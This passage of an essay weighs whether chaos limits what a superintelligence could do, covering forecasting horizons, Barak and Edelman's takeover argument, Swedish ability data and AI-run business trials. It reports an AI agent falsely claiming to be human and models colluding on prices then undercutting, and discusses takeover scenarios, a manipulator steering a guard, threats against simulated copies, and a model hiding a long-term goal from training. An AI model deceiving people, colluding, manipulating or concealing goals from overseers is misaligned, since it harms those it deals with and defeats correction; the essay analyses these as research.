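A manipulator that can't simulate its target exactly can still work with probabilities, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose it has three messages, and knows from experience that they persuade 20%, 30% and 45% of people like the target. It sends the third. With 1,000 targets it can expect about 450 successes, and will almost certainly get between 400 and 500, although it can't predict which people will be persuaded. With only one target, its first attempt will probably fail, but five independent attempts would raise its chance of success to 95%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since someone who has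 refused four times may have become suspicious.

Some threats rely on copies in a different way. AI Impacts discusses one in which a superintelligence claims to be simulating many copies of its victim and threatens to torture them unless the victim obeys. The victim might obey for fear of being one of the copies. AI Impacts doubts that the copies could be good enough, but they would only have to resemble the victim at the moment of the threat, even if they later made different choices. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to acausal trade, in which two agents who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. As AI Impacts points out, such a bargain can't rely on any choice that chaos determines.

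### Keeping the ball under control

The most common objection to the pinball argument is that it shows a limit on predicting the ball, not on the player's score. Heninger claimed that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet he also described how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back. His critics reply that this concedes the point, because a player who can keep doing this can go on scoring indefinitely.

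They are right about pinball. Whether a shot succeeds depends on how far an error can grow before the player next controls the ball. Suppose a player's aim is off by 0.1 mm, and errors grow fivefold at each bounce, as they do between Heninger's disks. After two bounces the ball is 2.5 mm off course and still enters a ramp a few centimetres wide. After six bounces the error would be about 1.5 metres, which is wider than the machine. A better player chooses shots with few bounces, and the calculation does not limit how many such shots she can make.

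The objection doesn't refute a narrower version of Heninger's claim. If the rules require the ball to bounce between the three disks, and the player can't touch it in the meantime, no amount of intelligence will keep it there for long. This limit applies to the task as defined. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists dozens of ways to get around such a definition, including moving the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine and bribing its owner. Many of these only convince other people that the player got a high score, which isn't the same as getting one. They are still relevant because a superintelligence might care about the result and not the rules.

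### When actions are few, slow or opposed

An agent can use control in place of prediction only if it can act often enough. The farmers in the American Economic Association's example choose a crop once, and a superintelligence in their position couldn't correct that choice in August either. It could choose a hardier crop or build a greenhouse, but both options have drawbacks.

Speed matters as much as the number of actions. Fusion experiments confine extremely unstable plasma by correcting it very quickly. Suppose a disturbance in the plasma grows tenfold every millisecond. A controller that responds in a tenth of a millisecond faces a disturbance 1.26 times its original size, while one that takes five milliseconds faces a disturbance that has grown 100,000-fold. An agent that thinks faster gains a great deal here, provided the magnets can keep up, but it gains much less if it has to wait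 for concrete to set or a parliament to vote.

Slow actions can still succeed if they rely on statistics. A government that stops subsidising insurance for houses on an exposed coast will reduce hurricane damage over the following decades without predicting any particular hurricane.

A chaotic system is harder to control when an opponent is also trying to influence it. Some critics argue that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect, but an opponent can use the same sensitivity. Suppose one country nudges a storm six days before it reaches land, and the effect of the nudge grows tenfold every two days. A rival that detects the change two days later can cancel it with a push ten times as large, which may still be tiny compared with the storm. The first country would have to predict whether its rival will respond, and the rival could decide by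 tossing a coin. A superintelligence might avoid this problem by hiding its nudge or disabling the rival's instruments, but its success would then depend on outwitting the rival as well as on the weather's sensitivity.

### How much regularity is left

Other critics object that if chaos is common, and plans need predictions that chaos makes impossible, then humans shouldn't be able to achieve much either. Yet people have built aircraft, cured diseases and travelled to the Moon, so the world must contain plenty of regularity that a planner can use. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better, one would have to show that humans have already used nearly all of that regularity.

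This is a good objection to the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim that. They say that chaos limits some particular abilities, and that many tasks undoubtedly still leave plenty of room to do better than people. Human success doesn't contradict them, because people also fail at the tasks Heninger and Johnson have in mind, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next year.

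The critics think there is no good reason to assume that little regularity is left. Anyone who argues that humans have nearly exhausted it would also have to explain why scientists keep making discoveries. But nobody can measure the unused regularity in the world as a whole, and the amount surely differs between fields. In weather forecasting, Zhang and colleagues estimate that useful forecasts could extend about five days further, a valuable but modest gain. Chaos theory gives no comparable figure for designing a drug or breaking into a computer network, and the limits there may have nothing to do with chaos.

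### Beating rivals

An agent can win a contest by doing better than its rivals, even if it falls well short of the theoretical maximum. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Branwen's website, responds to a related argument, that steeply rising computing requirements will keep AI weak. One of its replies makes a similar point, that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects.

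Even if chaos limits predictions to slightly better than chance, acting on many of them can produce a large advantage. For example, a trader in a market that chaos makes almost entirely unpredictable might be right on 52% of even-money bets. On a single bet, she is barely better off than someone tossing a coin. After 1,000 independent bets of equal size, she has an 89% chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 she is almost certain to be.

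This depends on repetition, since the trader's edge remains 52% to 48% in a contest decided by one unpredictable event. Starting resources matter too. Even a perfect chess player would lose to a competent amateur after giving up enough pieces. And a superintelligence can't improve on what people already do perfectly, so it could only draw with a careful human at tic-tac-toe. Whether it could overpower humanity depends on factors like these, including how much access to money, machines and people it starts with. AI Impacts itself thinks humans assisted by narrower AI probably couldn't compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

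### Persuasion in practice

Critics also point out that people already manipulate one another without superhuman intelligence. Swindlers can't simulate anyone's brain, but they can succeed the same way the manipulator with three messages does, by saying things that work on many people and adjusting to each reply.

Influence therefore doesn't require exact predictions of individuals. But the success of human manipulators doesn't show how much better a superintelligence could be, so AI Impacts may be right to suggest that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low.

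This kind of influence falls far short of the "precise, long-term control" over a person that Heninger and Johnson doubt a superintelligence could gain. A swindler can ignore everyone who doesn't respond, but a manipulator who needs a particular guard to open a particular door on Tuesday, against her training and her interests, has to succeed with her. If the guard's thoughts drift unpredictably after each conversation, a superintelligence would have to keep talking to her, and her employer could interrupt it by changing her shift. Researchers could test this by giving an AI one chosen person, an act that the person has reason to refuse, and a fixed date, then comparing its success rate with that of a skilled human manipulator.

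## Whether intelligence matters less as the horizon lengthens

A superintelligence might be much better than people at tasks that take a week and only slightly better at planning the next ten years. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that something like this is likely. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science within a few decades, but to have a much smaller advantage at setting the strategy of a company or a country. In a preface to a copy on the forum LessWrong, they note that these views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

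### Where extra skill helps most

The argument starts from the forecast horizon, beyond which even a sophisticated method is no better than a simple baseline. Suppose two forecasters' errors double every day until they reach the baseline's error, set at 100. The better forecaster starts with an error of 1 and the other with 8.

| Lead time | Better forecaster's error | Other forecaster's error | Advantage |
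|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 days | 4 | 32 | 28 |
| 4 days | 16 | 100 | 84 |
| 6 days | 64 | 100 | 36 |
| 7 days | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Intelligence gives the largest advantage at middle horizons. Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that nobody beats chance.

Barak and Edelman think companies and countries become unpredictable because so many people interact in them over so long a time. They call such systems chaotic, but only in the loose sense that small differences at the start can have large effects. If nobody can tell where a strategy will lead in ten years, an elaborate plan of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", has little advantage over a simple one.

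### Human and AI chief executives

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In the first firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can check. The second firm's AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of what happens in millions of possible continuations. The owners would have to trust the strategy for years before they saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman found almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubted that a sensible board would accept one.

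The human chief executive in this comparison has AI help because the essay is about whether an AI with its own long-term goals could take control from humanity. By the time such an AI existed, people would also have powerful AI systems for short-term work such as writing code and securing computers. To win against people with this help, the AI would have to gain a large advantage from long-term planning itself.

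Barak and Edelman also think that people could use much of what a long-term planner discovers, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Scientists took many generations to arrive at quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few years.

This defence works only if the short-term systems don't have long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks gives a system no reason to develop them. A language model such as GPT-3, which learned to predict one word at a time, could get a high total score over a long text by writing "blah" again and again, since after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. One critic replied that a system might pick up a long-term goal by accident and then do well at its short tasks so that further training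 wouldn't change the goal. Its performance on those tasks therefore wouldn't show whether it had such a goal.

### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also use evidence about people. In *Who Becomes A Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) collected Swedish men's scores on military tests of cognitive ability taken at about age 18. Scores range from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

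| Occupation | Average cognitive score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 |

Politicians and chief executives score lower on cognitive ability than doctors, economists and lawyers, although most of them earn more. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that such ability matters less in jobs with longer-range decisions. If it were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population.

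The figures for chief executives suggest the opposite. The head of a large firm has to plan for more people than the head of a small one, and probably further ahead, yet the average score rises from 5.8 to 6.7 with the size of the firm. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, found a similar rise in military test data on 1.3 million Swedish men. In the largest firms, those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, chief executives averaged 7.2, compared with 7.1 for engineers, 6.7 for lawyers and 7.5 for doctors. Most of the gap that Barak and Edelman pointed to disappears in these firms. This doesn't prove that large firms need cleverer leaders, because they pay more and can choose from more candidates.

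Firms also choose leaders for other qualities. The military had psychologists interview each man and rate traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and Adams and colleagues give it nearly twice the weight. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for cognitive ability, the psychologists' rating and height combined.

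Few people are outstanding in every respect, so a firm that wants a charismatic leader may have to accept a less intelligent one. AI Impacts points out that this trade-off would also explain the Swedish data. The scores would look the same even if intelligence were very useful to a chief executive. Doctors' scores may be high partly because Swedish universities select students by their school grades, regardless of what the job requires.

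It's also debatable which jobs have long horizons. A reader of the essay objected that scientists may work towards a goal for decades. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. But many companies concentrate on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election.

The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence for the claim about horizons. They are weaker still as evidence about superintelligence, because doctors and the heads of large firms in the table differ by only about a third of a standard deviation. A comparison over such a small range can't show what an agent far outside the human range would gain.

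### Small advantages that add up

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence probably brings smaller gains in less predictable situations, but says Barak and Edelman haven't shown that the gains fall close to zero. It also questions their assumption that a forecaster needs only limited skill to use the simple rules that work best at long range. Finding a good rule can be hard. Someone judging whether a new restaurant will last ten years could start from the survival rate of all businesses, of restaurants, or of restaurants on that street, and these rates might differ greatly.

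A further objection is that many small short-range advantages can add up to a large long-range one, as they did for the trader who was right on 52% of her bets. Suppose that two firms each have half of a market, and every week the winner of that week's contest takes 2% of the whole market from the loser. The cleverer firm wins 55% of the weeks because it is slightly better at forecasting the week ahead. Neither firm can foresee anything further off. If they continue until one has the whole market, the probability that the cleverer firm gets it is

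$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{n}}$$

where *p* is its chance of winning each week and *n* is how many more weeks it must win than lose, here 25. The result is 99.3%, and the contest lasts a little under five years on average. An observer who knows the 55% figure can predict who will dominate the market years ahead, but can't say with any confidence who will win next week.

The objection is strong against the idea that people could compete without AI, but Barak and Edelman's human chief executive also has AI forecasts. If both firms forecast the next week equally well, each has a 50% chance of taking the whole market. The AI-run firm then has an advantage only if having a person in charge holds the other firm back, for example because the person takes a day to approve decisions that the AI-run firm makes in a minute. If this lets the AI-run firm win 51% of the weeks, its chance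 of taking the whole market rises to 73%, though the contest would last about 11 years on average.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion therefore requires the remaining advantage to be extremely small, or the contest to have few rounds. The way forecast errors grow with lead time doesn't establish either condition. But the example leaves out things that could help the human side. A government might break up a firm that was close to a monopoly, and the losing firm could copy what its rival did well.

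### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason to expect AI to be better at short-range work. Suppose that in reinforcement learning the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *d* of making success impossible. As with the 20-step plan, the chances multiply, so the proportion of attempts that earn the reward is

$$(1-d)^H$$

If *d* is 10%, about 35% of attempts succeed over 10 steps, but about one in 38,000 succeeds over 100 steps. A system that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. The game-playing program AlphaZero could avoid this problem because chess allows few moves at each turn, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Barak and Edelman noted that an agent acting in the real world can't go back and try again in this way.

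AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. METR's estimate of the length of task they can finish has grown to about a working week of human effort. This is consistent with the formula, because *d* can fall. If it falls from 10% to 1%, 37% of attempts succeed over 100 steps. A model that has learned a great deal from text makes fewer fatal mistakes when this kind of training begins. Developers can also reward partial progress and restart a software task from a saved copy, much as AlphaZero can return to an earlier position.

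These methods are less useful for business or political strategy. Nobody can run the same company for ten years a thousand times over. A simulation can be repeated, but it teaches good strategy only if it resembles the real world enough. Barak and Edelman were right that learning from distant rewards is difficult, but this difficulty has held back progress on long software tasks less than their argument suggested. Their claim is still largely untested for plans that last years.

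### AI agents that run businesses

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests whether AI agents can run a business over a long period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main simulation, in which an agent operates a vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with $500 and exchanges between 3,000 and 6,000 messages in a run.

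Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, which TechFeed says was the highest on the leaderboard in July 2026. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that this model did much worse than the earlier Opus 4.7.

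In another version of the test, several models compete and can email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It finished with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. Opus 5 had no lead once its competitors could react to it, though this was only one round.

Real businesses have been harder for AI agents to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts how an agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office at first lost money, gave steep discounts to staff who pressed for them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Another agent started with $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that it went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

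In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and two human employees. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, put the early loss at about $13,000. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

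Luna also had trouble following its own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only the first two weeks, which is too short to show whether the café can make a profit.

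These failures don't confirm that intelligence matters less over long periods. A competent manager can avoid ordering too many candles or forgetting a policy without foreseeing the following year. The gap between $11,182 and $63,000 in the simulation suggests that skill still matters a great deal over a year, probably because the year consists of many small decisions. But Andon Labs designed the simulated market and may have made it more predictable than a real one.

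None of these trials tests Barak and Edelman's comparison directly. To do that, researchers would have to give equal money to human managers with AI advisers and to AI agents working alone, then compare their results across many similar businesses over several years.

### Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that unpredictability limits what intelligence can do, but expects far more from AI than Barak and Edelman do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists limits on a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, rules and habits that people won't change, the laws of physics, and intrinsic complexity. As an example of intrinsic complexity, he writes that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, only slightly further ahead than people and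 computers can now.

The horizon formula for chaos supports Dario Amodei's claim that even powerful AI couldn't predict chaotic systems much better than we can now. But he treats intrinsic complexity as one limit among several, and expects AI to find ways around many of the others over time. He suggested that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. This is consistent with his claim about chaos, because researchers can test a drug in repeated experiments without forecasting the movement of every molecule. It's too early to judge his prediction about biology, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when much more powerful AI arrives.

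In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to surpass people as chess does.

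Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but it is less secure now that AI systems roughly match professionals on questions a few months ahead. A small AI lead might not settle whether the prediction is wrong, because they didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful.

Results at different lead times could help distinguish Narayanan and Kapoor's view from Barak and Edelman's. If AI systems clearly beat trained teams on questions three months ahead but not five years ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong and the results would fit Barak and Edelman's argument. A clear AI lead at five years would count against both views. Neither result would refute Amodei's point about chaos, since forecasts of world events may fail mainly because forecasters lack information.
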